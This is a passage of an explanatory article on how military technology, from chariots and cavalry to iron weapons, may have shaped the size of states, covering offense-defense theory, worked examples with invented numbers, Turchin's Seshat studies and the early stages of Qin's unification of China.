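# Military technology and the size of states, from chariots and gunpowder to nuclear weapons and AI

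## How could a weapon change how large a state can be?

States have ranged in size from city-states that a traveler could cross on foot in a day to the Mongol and British empires, each of which covered more than 20 million square kilometers at its height. Scholars have explained the difference by terrain, trade, religion, marriages between ruling families and the quality of administration. A long-standing alternative is that a new weapon, or a new way of using an old one, can change the resources needed to attack, to defend or to keep a population under control, and that some states survive the change while others do not. Writers have applied this idea to chariots, siege cannon, fortresses, mass infantry and nuclear weapons, and in recent years to artificial intelligence.

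The thesis has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, weapons determine the size of states more or less directly, so a historian who knew a period's weapons could guess its map. In the weak version, weapons set a range of workable sizes, and inheritance, geography, commerce or luck determines where in that range a state falls. The weak version is more plausible but harder to test, because a wide enough range is compatible with almost any map.

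### The chain from weapon to map

In an invented example, gunsmiths learn to cast a cannon that breaches a town wall in a week, where starving the town out used to take a year. An attacking prince now has to pay his army for a week instead of a year. The town must build a stronger wall, hire soldiers to keep the guns at a distance, or find a protector. Each option requires money or giving up some independence, and a town with little land has little to tax. Some towns choose one of these options, while others surrender or join the prince by treaty before the guns arrive, and their taxes then go toward more guns. The prince keeps expanding until the next district would cost more to take, garrison and tax than it brings in.

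A prince who uses cannon to expand his state can fail at any step. The town he attacks may have allies who buy cannon too. He may win the siege but lack the clerks to collect the taxes. Or a provincial governor may get hold of the new guns and use them against him.

A *polity* is any self-governing political unit, from a city-state or a lordship to an empire. The *offense-defense balance*, as defined in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998), is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A high ratio means that defense has the advantage.

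The more an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of defense, the smaller a state can be and still hold out against a larger neighbor. Suppose two neighboring states raise the same revenue from each square kilometer, and the larger can spend its whole military budget against the smaller. If the attacker must spend three units to overcome each unit of defense, a state one-third the size of its neighbor can hold out. If the attacker must spend only 1.5 units, the smaller state must be at least two-thirds the size of the larger one to be safe.

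The *minimum viable size* is the smallest polity that can pay for its own defense against the threats it faces. Smaller polities survive only if others protect them or leave them alone. The *maximum holdable size* is the largest territory that one center can defend, tax and keep from breaking away. When the minimum rises, small polities become part of larger ones. This is called *consolidation*, the concentration of territory in fewer or larger polities by conquest, merger or inheritance. A rise in the maximum permits consolidation but does not force it, because a ruler who could hold more land may still have neighbors strong enough to keep him from taking any.

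### Attack or defense, cost, and control

Three properties of a weapon can affect how large a state can be: whether it favors attack or defense, how much it costs, and whether a central ruler can monopolize it. These properties vary independently, though accounts of weapons and state size often conflate them. A thick stone fortress and an earth bank with a ditch both favor the defender, but the fortress may cost a hundred times as much. A heavy siege gun and a hand weapon may both help an attacker, but only the gun needs a foundry, skilled crews and draft animals, which a government can supervise directly.

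Some weapons have a high *fixed cost*, which is what the buyer must spend before getting any protection at all, for example on a foundry, a shipyard or a ring of walls. High fixed costs produce *economies of scale in defense*, meaning that the cost of protecting each person or square kilometer falls as a polity grows. Weapons that a community can buy one at a time, such as spears, give a large polity much less of a cost advantage.

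A defensive weapon can favor either small or large polities, depending on how much it costs. Where defense is cheap, villages and towns can protect themselves, and small polities survive beside large ones. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in his 1978 essay on how fear drives states to arm, compared fortifications in some periods to the pistol of the American West, because they let the weak stand up to the strong. Expensive defenses have the opposite effect, because a small polity must either go without modern fortifications or ruin itself building them. Historians associate this predicament with the artillery fortresses of sixteenth-century Italy.

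Rebels can also use defensive weapons. If a garrison changes sides, the walls that stopped foreign kings will stop its own king too, so an empire of towns that are hard to storm must either keep them content or besiege them one by one. Easier defense therefore lowers the maximum size a state can hold together as well as the minimum size at which it can survive.

| Type of weapon | Minimum viable size | Maximum holdable size |
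|---|---|---|
| Defensive, cheap, open to anyone | Falls: towns can protect themselves | Falls: provinces can resist the center |
| Defensive, expensive, open only to a rich center | Rises: small polities cannot pay | Rises: the center secures its frontier, and rebels have nothing to match it |
| Offensive, cheap, open to anyone | Rises: every stretch of border needs more guarding | Usually falls: raiders and rebels gain too |
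| Offensive, expensive, open only to a rich center | Rises: small polities can neither resist nor retaliate | Rises: the center can retake a province that breaks away |

These entries are based on reasoning about incentives, not data, and real weapons fit the rows poorly. A weapon can also change rows over time, since a gun that only kings could afford in one century may be affordable for any merchant company in the next.

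Defensive strength can help a conqueror keep what he has taken. Jervis pointed out that if soldiers can dig effective defenses quickly, an attacker who wins early can then defend the captured land, as the German army did in France during the First World War. If good defenses take years of peacetime building, the attacker gets no such help. So a defensive advantage slows changes to borders, including those that would undo an earlier conquest.

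The other complication is that a growing offensive advantage may not always raise the military spending a state needs to survive. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, analyzed a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They found that the states' welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, because modest forces are then enough to deter an attack. Welfare falls as offense improves and later recovers part of the loss, so it is lowest somewhere in the middle. The model takes the two states as given and does not predict their size.

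### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how a change in military cost can become a larger change in area. All the figures in it are invented.

Imagine a circular polity on a flat plain. It collects 10 units of revenue a year from each square kilometer and pays 100 units a year to defend each kilometer of border. Its revenue depends on its area, which is π times the square of the radius. Its defense bill depends on its circumference, which is 2π times the radius. With the radius written as R, the polity breaks even when

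10 × πR² = 100 × 2πR,

which gives R = 20 kilometers and an area of about 1,257 square kilometers. That is the minimum viable size on this plain. A smaller circle has too much border for its land.

If a new weapon doubles the cost of defending the border to 200 units per kilometer, the break-even radius doubles to 40 kilometers and the area quadruples to about 5,027 square kilometers.

| Radius (km) | Area (km²) | Revenue | Border cost at 100 per km | Border cost at 200 per km |
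|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 314 | 3,142 | 6,283 | 12,566 |
| 20 | 1,257 | 12,566 | 12,566 | 25,133 |
| 40 | 5,027 | 50,265 | 25,133 | 50,265 |
| 100 | 31,416 | 314,159 | 62,832 | 125,664 |

The polity with a radius of 20 kilometers could pay for its defense before the change, but defense now costs twice its revenue. The one with a radius of 100 kilometers spent a fifth of its revenue on the border before and now spends two-fifths, which it can still afford. Neither polity's courage or quality of government has changed. The table also shows economies of scale in defense. At the original price, protecting a square kilometer costs 10 units in the smaller polity and 2 units in the larger one.

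In general, the break-even radius equals twice the border cost per kilometer divided by the revenue per square kilometer. Wealth therefore matters as much as weapons. If trade or better farming raised revenue to 20 units per square kilometer, a polity with the original border cost could survive with a radius of only 10 kilometers, a quarter of the original area. Because a rich city can survive at a size too small for a poor one, a historian who finds small polities surviving has to ask whether strong walls or customs revenue sustained them.

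The upper limit needs a separate calculation that ignores border costs. Suppose the cost of holding a square kilometer (garrisons, officials, messengers, occasional punitive expeditions) is zero in the capital and rises by 0.05 units with each kilometer of distance. Land still yields 10 units per square kilometer, so it covers the cost of holding it up to 200 kilometers from the capital. A circle with that radius has an area of about 125,700 square kilometers. If better roads or a weapon that only the center has cut the increase to 0.025 units per kilometer, the limit moves to 400 kilometers and the area is again four times as large, at about 502,700 square kilometers.

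A state can afford to expand past the point where new districts pay for themselves. At 200 kilometers the outermost district breaks even, but the realm still runs a healthy surplus. A ruler who valued size above income could spend that surplus on provinces that lose money. With the original figures, he would exhaust it at a radius of 300 kilometers. Empires have often kept frontier districts that cost more than they yielded, for prestige or to hold an enemy at a distance.

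With both border and distance costs included, a polity under the original figures is solvent only at a radius between about 22 and 278 kilometers. Doubling the border cost narrows the range to between about 48 and 252 kilometers, so more expensive defense rules out the smallest polities and also lowers the maximum size. At a border cost of 375 units per kilometer, only a polity with a radius of 150 kilometers is solvent, and above that cost no polity of any size on this plain is solvent.

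The cost of defending a kilometer of border depends on how large a force the neighboring polity can bring to one spot, but the example treats it as fixed. Once one polity has conquered several others, it can bring a larger force, and defense becomes more expensive for those still independent. A modest advantage in weapons could therefore start a long run of conquests, and most of the later ones would owe more to the conqueror's accumulated size than to the original weapon. Alliances counteract this by letting several small polities pool their budgets without merging.

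### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave one of the earliest systematic statements of the thesis in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He held that military organization shapes a society mainly by distributing the ability to use violence, and he thought economic power ultimately derived from that ability. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he argued in his chapter on the size of political units that power generally becomes concentrated when attack predominates over defense and tends to be more dispersed when defense predominates.

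Andreski also considered factors other than attack and defense. The same chapter has separate headings for transport and communication, the question of arms or organization, the monopoly of superior technique, contrary effects, and how armies pay and equip their soldiers. Writing in the first decade of the nuclear age, he judged that technical and military conditions made "world hegemony fully possible" because transport had improved and organized forces had a growing advantage over unarmed populations. Both reasons concern control after conquest and have little to do with whether attack beats defense on the battlefield. No state has established such a hegemony in the seven decades since, but Andreski claimed only that it had become feasible.

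The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a party's military strength is greatest at home and declines with distance, at a rate he named the loss-of-strength gradient. In a hypothetical example, state A has a strength of 100 at home, state B has 60, and their capitals are 200 kilometers apart. If each loses 0.3 units of strength per kilometer, A has only 40 units left at B's capital, too few to defeat B's 60. B is therefore safe despite being much weaker. The two are evenly matched about 167 kilometers from A's capital, so one would expect the border to be there. If a railway or a better supply system cuts the loss to 0.15 units per kilometer, A arrives with 70 units, and B can no longer survive by its own strength.

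In general, B is safe as long as the difference in home strength is smaller than the gradient multiplied by the distance. Things other than weapons can flatten the gradient, including ships, roads, horses and tinned food. Distance, as Boulding uses the term, is closer to the cost of transport than to kilometers on a map, so two ports on the same sea may be nearer to each other than two valleys on either side of a mountain.

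Researchers still use the gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on international conflict has neglected it when comparing the power of states. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* combines the gradient with economies of scale in the production of violence, and reports an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict. Higher fixed costs made participants more likely to end up with exclusive territories, and the median participant behaved much as the model predicted in every version of the experiment. The result supports the model's logic, but because the participants were not ruling real states, it provides little evidence of how strongly that logic affected any historical state. It does suggest that the cost of entering a conflict deserves as much attention as the strength of attack.

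In *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), the political scientist George Quester traced the balance between attack and defense through a long stretch of military history. He linked periods of offensive advantage with war and empire, and periods of defensive advantage with peace and the independence of smaller units. Jervis reached a similar view at about the same time, and added that when conquest is quick and easy, rulers also use force at home, for instance to destroy the feudal barons. A king who breaks his own barons and a king who annexes a neighbor are both eliminating centers of armed power that could formerly hold out, though the two processes look different on a map.

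Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state tries to expand until the cost of the next gain equals or exceeds the benefit. On this view, a military innovation matters because it changes the cost. In the worked example, a ruler who presses on to 300 kilometers instead of stopping at 200 breaks Gilpin's rule. Economic historians had already taken up the problem. Bean's *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973), for example, argued that artillery played a large part in the rise of Europe's national states.

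The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore later added another limit on the size of states, the variety of their people. David Friedman's review of their book *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute describes the trade-off. A large nation spreads the cost of public goods such as defense over more taxpayers, so each pays less. An army that protects one town in a valley, for example, protects the others at little extra cost. But a larger population is also more varied, so a single policy on language, religion, law or schooling suits fewer of its members.

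People who fear war have reason to accept a large state that suits them poorly, because it protects them, but that reason weakens as the fear recedes. *War, Peace and the Size of Countries* (2005) models the size distribution of countries as depending on the likelihood, benefits and costs of conflict. It finds that better-defined international property rights, which make borders more secure in law, may lead countries to break up and local conflicts to multiply. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* argues that a more peaceful world may save less public money than hoped, because defense can cost more per head in smaller countries that face more regional conflicts.

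Present-day figures partly support this explanation. Government spending is a smaller share of income in countries with larger populations. Defense spending shows no such clear pattern, partly because small countries can rely on larger allies, as much of NATO relies on the United States.

In Alesina and Spolaore's models, states can shrink without any change in military technology, because the threat of war has fallen or the law has made borders safer, and they can grow because neighbors have become more hostile. A correlation between a new weapon and larger states is therefore weak evidence that the weapon caused the growth, until someone has shown that the general level of threat did not change at the same time for other reasons.

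### Can anyone measure the offense-defense balance?

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy showed that writers disagreed about what the offense-defense balance meant, which has been a problem for this research ever since. Some meant how easy it was to conquer territory. Others meant how easy it was to defeat an enemy's army, how mobile particular weapons were, how much states spent on attack relative to defense, or the advantage of striking first. These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon, such as a long-range missile, which can destroy a city but cannot occupy land.

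Levy also objected that writers often inferred the balance between offense and defense from the events it was supposed to explain. This circular reasoning is easy to fall into when explaining state size. Someone notices that large empires formed in a certain period, concludes that offense had the advantage, and then cites that advantage as the reason the empires formed. No evidence could count against this claim. Dating the weapon independently helps a little, but it doesn't establish whether the weapon favored attack in practice.

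Six years before Levy wrote, Jervis had offered a partial remedy by separating two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces that both sides already have. The first question bears on which states can afford to survive, and the second mostly on how wars break out. Much of the confusion that Levy found comes from answering one question with evidence about the other.

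Glaser and Kaufmann answered the critics more fully in 1998. They argued that a ratio of costs gives the theory the agreed definition it had lacked, and that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measurement. In principle, an analyst can estimate this ratio before a war by working out what force an attacker would need against a given defense, then test the estimate against the war's outcome. Their approach drew new criticism, as they had expected it might. Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged the theory's usefulness in a set of letters, *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, and its defenders replied. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists that substantially affects the likelihood and severity of war.

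One of those defenders, Stephen Van Evera, used a far wider definition, in which the balance combines military technology and doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomatic arrangements such as defensive alliances. That may be sensible for predicting wars, since a general planning an invasion has to consider mountains and alliances as well as guns. But it is a poor choice for explaining the size of states. Geography and social organization are the main rivals to the military explanation, and a definition that includes them makes it impossible to separate their effects from those of weapons. The narrower ratio of costs allows that separation, provided that whoever uses it compares weapons on the same ground and between similar armies.

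Even the narrow ratio is not a fixed property of a weapon. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's (2019) simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack, growing investment by both sides favors the offense at first and the defense later. In an invasion, a few defenders on a long border leave gaps that a slightly larger attacking force can pass through, whereas armies large enough to man the whole line leave none. The same rifle could then favor attack between poor, thinly populated polities and defense between rich, crowded ones. If so, the size of polities both affects the balance and is affected by it, and a historian cannot tell from the weapon alone whether it favored offense.

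People at the time also often misjudged whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Bismarck's wars against Austria and France were quick and decisive, and European governments concluded that the next war would favor the attacker too. They built up their armies and secured allies in advance, but the war they began in 1914 led to four years of trench warfare. Van Evera considers this mistake typical and argues that offensive dominance is more often imagined than real. Beliefs about the balance can still move borders, since a ruler who thinks conquest is easy will attempt it. But these beliefs are only evidence of why rulers attacked, not of how difficult attacking was.

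Useful evidence of a weapon's effect on state size shows how hard it was to take and hold territory, independently of how large states actually were. Examples include the cost of a siege gun or bastion relative to a prince's yearly revenue, how many weeks a town held out before and after the new weapon arrived, and how many soldiers it took to garrison a province. Such records are plentiful for some periods and almost absent for others, and they are scarcest for the earliest weapons that historians have credited with creating empires.

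## Did chariots and cavalry create the first large empires?

There are few records of what chariots and early cavalry cost, but archaeologists know roughly when horse warfare reached each region, and historians can estimate how large the states there later became. Peter Turchin, a biologist turned historian, has spent much of his career comparing the two. In *A theory for formation of large empires*, Turchin (2009) counted more than sixty empires that covered at least one million square kilometers at some time between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE, with the highest concentration in East Asia. He proposed that nomads on the Eurasian steppe and farmers along its edge had pushed each other into forming ever larger polities, which he presented as one route to a giant empire.

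### From the chariot to the mounted archer

The war chariot of the second millennium BCE was a light two-wheeled cart that two horses pulled and that carried a driver and an archer. The archer used a composite bow of wood, horn and sinew, which was powerful for its length and short enough to aim from a moving chariot. Chariots could circle slower infantry, shoot and withdraw, but they needed flat ground, trained teams and skilled wheelwrights. They spread from the edge of the steppe, and the Hyksos, a dynasty of foreign origin, brought them to Egypt.

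Organized cavalry appeared only after 1000 BCE, although suitable horses already existed. In *The Pivot of History*, Turchin describes two gene variants, one that made horses calmer and one that helped them bear weight. Both were rare around 3000 BCE and common by 2000 BCE. The historian Robert Drews attributes the later rise of cavalry to the jointed bronze bit, which gave riders much better control. Assyrian reliefs of the ninth century BCE still show cavalrymen working in pairs, one shooting while the other managed both horses. Once a rider could do both jobs alone, one man on one horse could replace a chariot crew and go where chariots could not.

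*Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare* (Turchin, Currie and Turner, 2016) dates the arrival of cavalry in each region. It treats cavalry as having arrived only once riders made up at least 5 percent of a region's army.

| Century | Some of the regions that mounted warfare reached |
|---|---|
| 10th BCE | Steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas |
| 9th BCE | Eastern Anatolia, northwestern Iran, Assyria |
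| 8th BCE | The rest of the Eurasian steppe |
| 7th BCE | Western Anatolia, Egypt |
| 6th BCE | Greece, central Europe, the Indus region |
| 4th BCE | Italy, northern China, northern India |
| 2nd BCE | Southern China |
| 4th CE | Korea, Japan |
| 16th CE | South and Central America |

Mounted men can gather for a single attack, or scatter, strike from an unexpected side and leave before infantry arrives. Farming states found it hard to retaliate because, as Bennett (2022) points out in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, nomads had no central settlements to capture and could retreat deep into the grassland. Most large farming states ended up paying them in luxury goods and trade concessions.

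Horses cost much less for herders who had grown up among them than for courts that had to buy or breed them. Herders' raids made each kilometer of border more expensive to guard, so nearby farming states had to be larger to survive. Courts that could afford their own cavalry could also reach rebellious provinces sooner, which let them hold more territory.

### A simulation in which war rewards cooperation

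Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested a longer chain of causes in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). In their theory, horse warfare makes war more intense, intense war eliminates societies with weak institutions, and the surviving institutions make very large states possible. These institutions include professional bureaucracies, schools that train officials, and religions that unite several peoples. They are a burden on each community that maintains them, and their benefits appear only in a large state.

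Their simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometers on a side. It starts in 1500 BCE with an independent polity in every farmed square and then repeats the following steps:

1. Military technologies begin in the squares that border the steppe and spread at random from neighbor to neighbor. No square ever loses one.
2. Each community occasionally gains a cooperative institution, but loses institutions far more often. If the yearly chance of gaining one were 1 in 1,000 and the chance of losing one were 19 in 1,000, communities would on average have only 5 percent of the possible institutions.
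3. Polities attack their neighbors. A polity's power grows with its number of squares multiplied by its average number of institutions, and mountains add to the defender's power. The attacker's chance of success is the difference between the two powers divided by their sum, or zero if the defender is stronger.
4. The winner annexes the square it attacked. The community there may then exchange its own institutions for the winner's, and this is likelier the more military technologies the attacker has and the flatter the land.
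5. Any polity may break up into single squares. The risk rises with its size and falls with its average number of institutions.

To see how the third step works, suppose an attacker has a power of 21 and a defender on flat land has a power of 7. The attacker's chance is 14 divided by 28, or 50 percent. If mountains raise the defender's power to 15, the chance drops to 6 divided by 36, or about 17 percent.

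Chariots and cavalry are not part of that calculation. In this model, better weapons make a beaten community more likely to adopt the victor's institutions, through conversion, assimilation, the replacement of its elite, expulsion or killing, but they do not improve an attacker's odds of winning. A defeated community may copy weak or strong institutions, but polities with strong institutions win more often, so frequent copying spreads strong institutions faster than communities lose them. The model therefore describes selection among institutions and does not test the simpler idea that horses made territory easier to conquer.

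To check the simulation's results, Turchin and colleagues mapped every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometers at 100-year intervals from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. For each of three thousand-year eras, they calculated how often each square belonged to such a polity. The 2,647 farmed squares gave 7,941 values to compare with the simulation. They then switched off parts of the model to see how much less closely it matched those values.

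| Version of the model | Share of the variance it explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology has no effect on copying | 16% |

The full model had 12 adjustable parameters, four of which substantially affected the results. Turchin and colleagues report that it explained about half the variance or more across a broad range of parameter values, so the match does not depend on one particular setting. But the 65 percent figure comes from settings that fit these particular maps well, and the maps' 7,941 values are not all independent, since an empire of three million square kilometers fills 300 squares at once.

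The drop from 65 to 16 percent shows how much this model depends on the steppe. An earlier simulation by Bennett explained 60 percent of the variance on the same kind of map without any diffusion from the steppe. In that simulation, population growth drives states to expand and then to split in civil wars, and the military efficiency of every farming state doubles in 700 BCE. However, it could not produce several of the largest empires, such as the Persian and the Roman, or the states of South Asia.

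Bennett also found faults in the 2013 simulation. It starts pressure from the steppe everywhere at once in 1500 BCE, generates thousands of tiny, short-lived states that no historian has recorded, and fails to reproduce the sharp growth of the largest states after 600 BCE. His newer model adds nomads who acquire cavalry around 1000 BCE and spread it along the steppe.

In Bennett's newer model, a state's reach depends on how many fighting men one supply officer can support per 100 kilometers of travel. Officers far from the depot need other officers to supply them, so strength at the border falls steeply with distance, much as in Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient. To match the growth of states after 600 BCE, supply efficiency has to roughly double, which states in the model achieve in response to the nomads. Cavalry thus explains the size of the largest empires in the model, but new states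 still spread mainly through collapse and civil war. Horses matter less than in the 2013 model, and they affect states through logistics instead of copied institutions.

### What the Seshat databank adds

Weapons and large states could also be linked because large states develop better weapons. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Rise of the war machines* using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information on 373 societies in 35 regions. They scored each society on 46 items, including weapons, armor, transport animals and fortifications, and looked for conditions in one century that predicted the score in the next.

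The best predictor of a polity's military score was its score a century earlier. Among the main causes tested, the arrival of iron and cavalry had the largest standardized effect, 0.047, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in that variable went with a rise of 0.047 standard deviations in the military score a century later. World population (0.039), nearness to the Silk Routes (0.027) and farm yields (0.020) had smaller effects. A polity's own population, territory and institutions had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that big states were simply better at acquiring weapons.

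*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The three outcomes were a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the specialization of its government. Size combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement on a scale where each unit means a tenfold increase.

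A variable that combined iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of size, hierarchy and government. Farm yields and how long a region had farmed also mattered, though 23 percent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE had produced no state above 100,000 square kilometers by 1500 CE. Irrigation, markets, money and moralizing gods had no consistent effect. The broader score for military technology predicted hierarchy and government, but its effect on size was not statistically significant.

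For size, the best equation was

next century's size = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16H,

where S is the present size, A is the farm yield in tons per hectare, L is the number of years since farming began, and H is 0 without iron or cavalry and 2 with both. Take a region that yields one ton per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years. Without iron or cavalry, size in the equation settles at about 4.6, which corresponds to a polity of some 36,000 people. With both, it settles at 6.0, or a million people, and covers about two-thirds of that distance in four centuries. Because the published coefficients are rounded, only the rough scale of the jump means anything. The delay agrees with the three or four centuries that Turchin and colleagues found between the arrival of cavalry and the first very large empires in each major region of Eurasia.

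Some researchers argue that cavalry must have led to large states, not the reverse, because herders without states invented mounted warfare. This reasoning holds for the invention of mounted warfare but not always for its spread. According to the 2016 chronology, the expansion of the Mauryan empire carried mounted warfare through most of India, and the Han conquest brought it to southern China.

The Seshat results also do not separate attack from defense. The military score includes walls and armor as well as weapons, and the variable that did best combines horses with iron, which farmers also used for plows and axes. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not statistically separate the effects of iron and cavalry, and that an unmeasured cause might lie behind both.

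Trade is an obvious candidate for such a cause. Many regions along the Silk Routes are among those closest to the steppe, and goods, crops and administrative techniques traveled these routes as well as weapons. Nearness to the routes predicted military technology in the 2021 study, but the 2022 test did not include it among its 17 causes. Another possible cause is how long a region had farmed. In a separate regression that accompanied the 2013 simulation, distance from the steppe was the strongest predictor of large states, followed by the long-term presence of farming and then elevation. Together, the three explained 42 percent of the variance.

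Farming could even have produced the institutions without cavalry. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the denser populations that intensive farming supports. People in dense populations deal with too many people to know them all personally, so formal rules have to replace acquaintance. Competition between societies is one of the constraints in the paper's model, but the pressure for institutions comes from density.

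Independent tests are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. Bennett, a co-author of both Seshat papers, adapted his maps from the 2013 study. According to Big Think, Turchin has said that most archaeologists oppose the warfare theory because they dislike the idea that war could have any good effects. Archaeologists could also oppose it because of the evidence.

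### Did iron arm the common soldier?

Historians disagree about the effects of iron weapons. William McNeill argued in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982) that chariots had given power to a small aristocracy, because a chariot, its horses and its crew's training cost far more than a farmer could pay. Iron ore was much more common than the copper and tin used in bronze. After smiths learned to work iron, from about 1200 BCE, ordinary farmers and herders could afford metal weapons, and McNeill thought this helped outsiders overthrow the chariot kingdoms.

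Drews agreed in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that chariots had dominated warfare, but he attributed their defeat to a change in tactics rather than to iron. He argued that massed foot soldiers, armed with javelins and a new type of long slashing sword, had learned to bring down the horses. Almost all swords were still bronze when the palaces of the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BCE, so on his account more people were drawn into fighting before cheap iron was available.

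Chariots also outlasted the collapse. In 853 BCE, at the battle of Qarqar, a Syrian coalition fielded 4,000 chariots, 2,000 cavalrymen and 55,000 infantry, according to figures that Turchin and colleagues cite. The figures come from an inscription by the Assyrian king who fought the coalition, and he had reason to exaggerate. Even so, the coalition probably did combine chariots, an aristocratic weapon, with a mass of foot soldiers.

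Cheap metal weapons should have helped rebels and small communities as much as kings, and the largest states did shrink after 1200 BCE. But the biggest empires yet seen formed within several centuries, so cheap weapons cannot have favored small polities for long. Because they were better organized, Assyria and later Persia could recruit, feed and command far more armed men than a village could.

Turchin argues that Rome and the early Chinese empires were short of horses, so they countered the threat of cavalry by recruiting enormous armies of foot soldiers. This extends his theory to empires that had little cavalry, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a large empire now counts as support whether its army relied on cavalry or infantry. The argument fits Rome rather poorly, because Rome's main opponents while it was conquering the Mediterranean were Carthage, the Greek kingdoms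 and the Gauls, none of them steppe nomads.

### Large states without horses

The 2022 paper divides the growth in maximum empire size among three changes in weaponry. Bronze weapons, which spread from about 3000 BCE, preceded the first states above 100,000 square kilometers, Akkad in Mesopotamia and Old Kingdom Egypt. Chariots preceded states roughly ten times as large, including New Kingdom Egypt, which passed one million square kilometers. The last step, to more than three million, followed iron and cavalry and was about a threefold increase from the peak of the chariot age. Any claim that cavalry raised the maximum from 100,000 to three million square kilometers therefore wrongly includes the growth that followed bronze weapons and chariots.

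Turchin and colleagues say that the maximum then stayed around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years. But the Mongol empire was more than six times that size at its height, so the figure is better read as a usual upper limit than as a true maximum.

The largest proportional jump in territory came before chariots and cavalry. Seshat's *Polity Territory* puts Uruk, in southern Mesopotamia, at about 2,000 square kilometers in the early fourth millennium BCE. Akkad, more than a thousand years later, was at least fifty times as large. Its soldiers fought on foot, and the war vehicles known in Mesopotamia at the time were heavy wagons drawn by relatives of the donkey. In Old Kingdom Egypt, the Nile made it easy to move officials, grain and troops the length of the country without horses.

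Turchin and colleagues treat bronze as an earlier military revolution, which lets a general theory of weapons and state size include Akkad. But anyone who starts with a growth in state size and looks for a new weapon in the preceding centuries will nearly always find one. The case is stronger for horses than for bronze because cavalry reached different regions at very different times, which makes it possible to check whether larger states followed its arrival in each region.

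Estimates of territory are imprecise. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) uses the Neo-Babylonian empire as an example. Turchin's list of the largest empires leaves it out because it falls below one million square kilometers. The modern countries at its core cover 746,000 square kilometers, and its kings also held parts of Arabia and Turkey, so whether it passes the threshold depends on what counts as control.

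The Americas offer the best test outside Eurasia. Horses spread into the Great Plains in the seventeenth century, and by the eighteenth the Comanche dominated the southern plains and were raiding deep into Mexico, which supports the view that horses extended a polity's reach. But the Inca had already built an empire of more than a million square kilometers without horses, and in mountains, which are an obstacle to large states in the 2013 simulation.

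Turchin and colleagues point out that the Inca had llamas to carry supplies. A llama can carry a light pack but not a soldier, so llamas can have done little to help armies attack. If they help to explain the Inca empire, it is because they made long-distance transport easier. Some of the statistical effect attributed to cavalry in Eurasia may also come from easier transport.

The Aztecs, who had to move everything on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometers by the same team's estimate, even though their capital had at least 150,000 people. The contrast with the Inca partly reflects how the two empires ruled. The Aztecs left many defeated rulers in place and took tribute from them, and counting these tributaries would make the empire several times larger.

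## How did Qin conquer the other Chinese states, and how much did weapons matter?

Unlike the Aztecs, Qin removed the rulers it defeated and governed their land through its own officials. It began as a minor power in the Wei River valley, on the western edge of the Chinese world. In 221 BCE its king conquered the last of his rivals and took the title of First Emperor. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin attributed this unification to advances that favored offense over defense. But Qin's rivals had much the same weapons, so any such advances would have helped them too.

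### From about 148 states to one

The kings of the Zhou dynasty had granted land to relatives, who ruled it as hereditary lords. After a tribal attack in 771 BCE, the Zhou court moved east and the lords became effectively independent. Historians call the years from 770 to 481 BCE the Spring and Autumn period, and those from 480 to 221 BCE the Warring States period. Records of activity exist for about 148 states in the first period, of which 22 survived into the second (Chen 2024, *State Formation and Bureaucratization*). The seven dominant survivors were Qin, Chu, Qi, Yan, Han, Zhao and Wei.

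About 85 percent of the recorded states had therefore disappeared by 480 BCE, when nobles in chariots still led most armies. Many of these states were little more than a walled town and its fields, so the fall in their number overstates how much territory changed hands. Still, mass infantry and cavalry came too late to explain why so many states disappeared.

The pace of conquest also depended on politics inside the larger states. The northern state of Jin conquered seventeen states in the seventh century BCE but only three between 592 and 453 BCE, according to the sociologist Dingxin Zhao's *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process* (2004). During the later period, Jin's great families were fighting each other. In 453 BCE the three remaining families divided Jin into Han, Zhao and Wei, so the number of large states rose for a while.

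The later dates come mostly from the political scientist Victoria Hui's article *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), which she expanded into a book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005).

| Year BCE | Event |
|---|---|
| 356 and 350 | Qin reforms its government and army |
| 316 | Qin conquers Sichuan |
| 293 | Qin destroys the best troops of Han and Wei |
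| 284 | A coalition crushes Qi, until then Qin's strongest rival |
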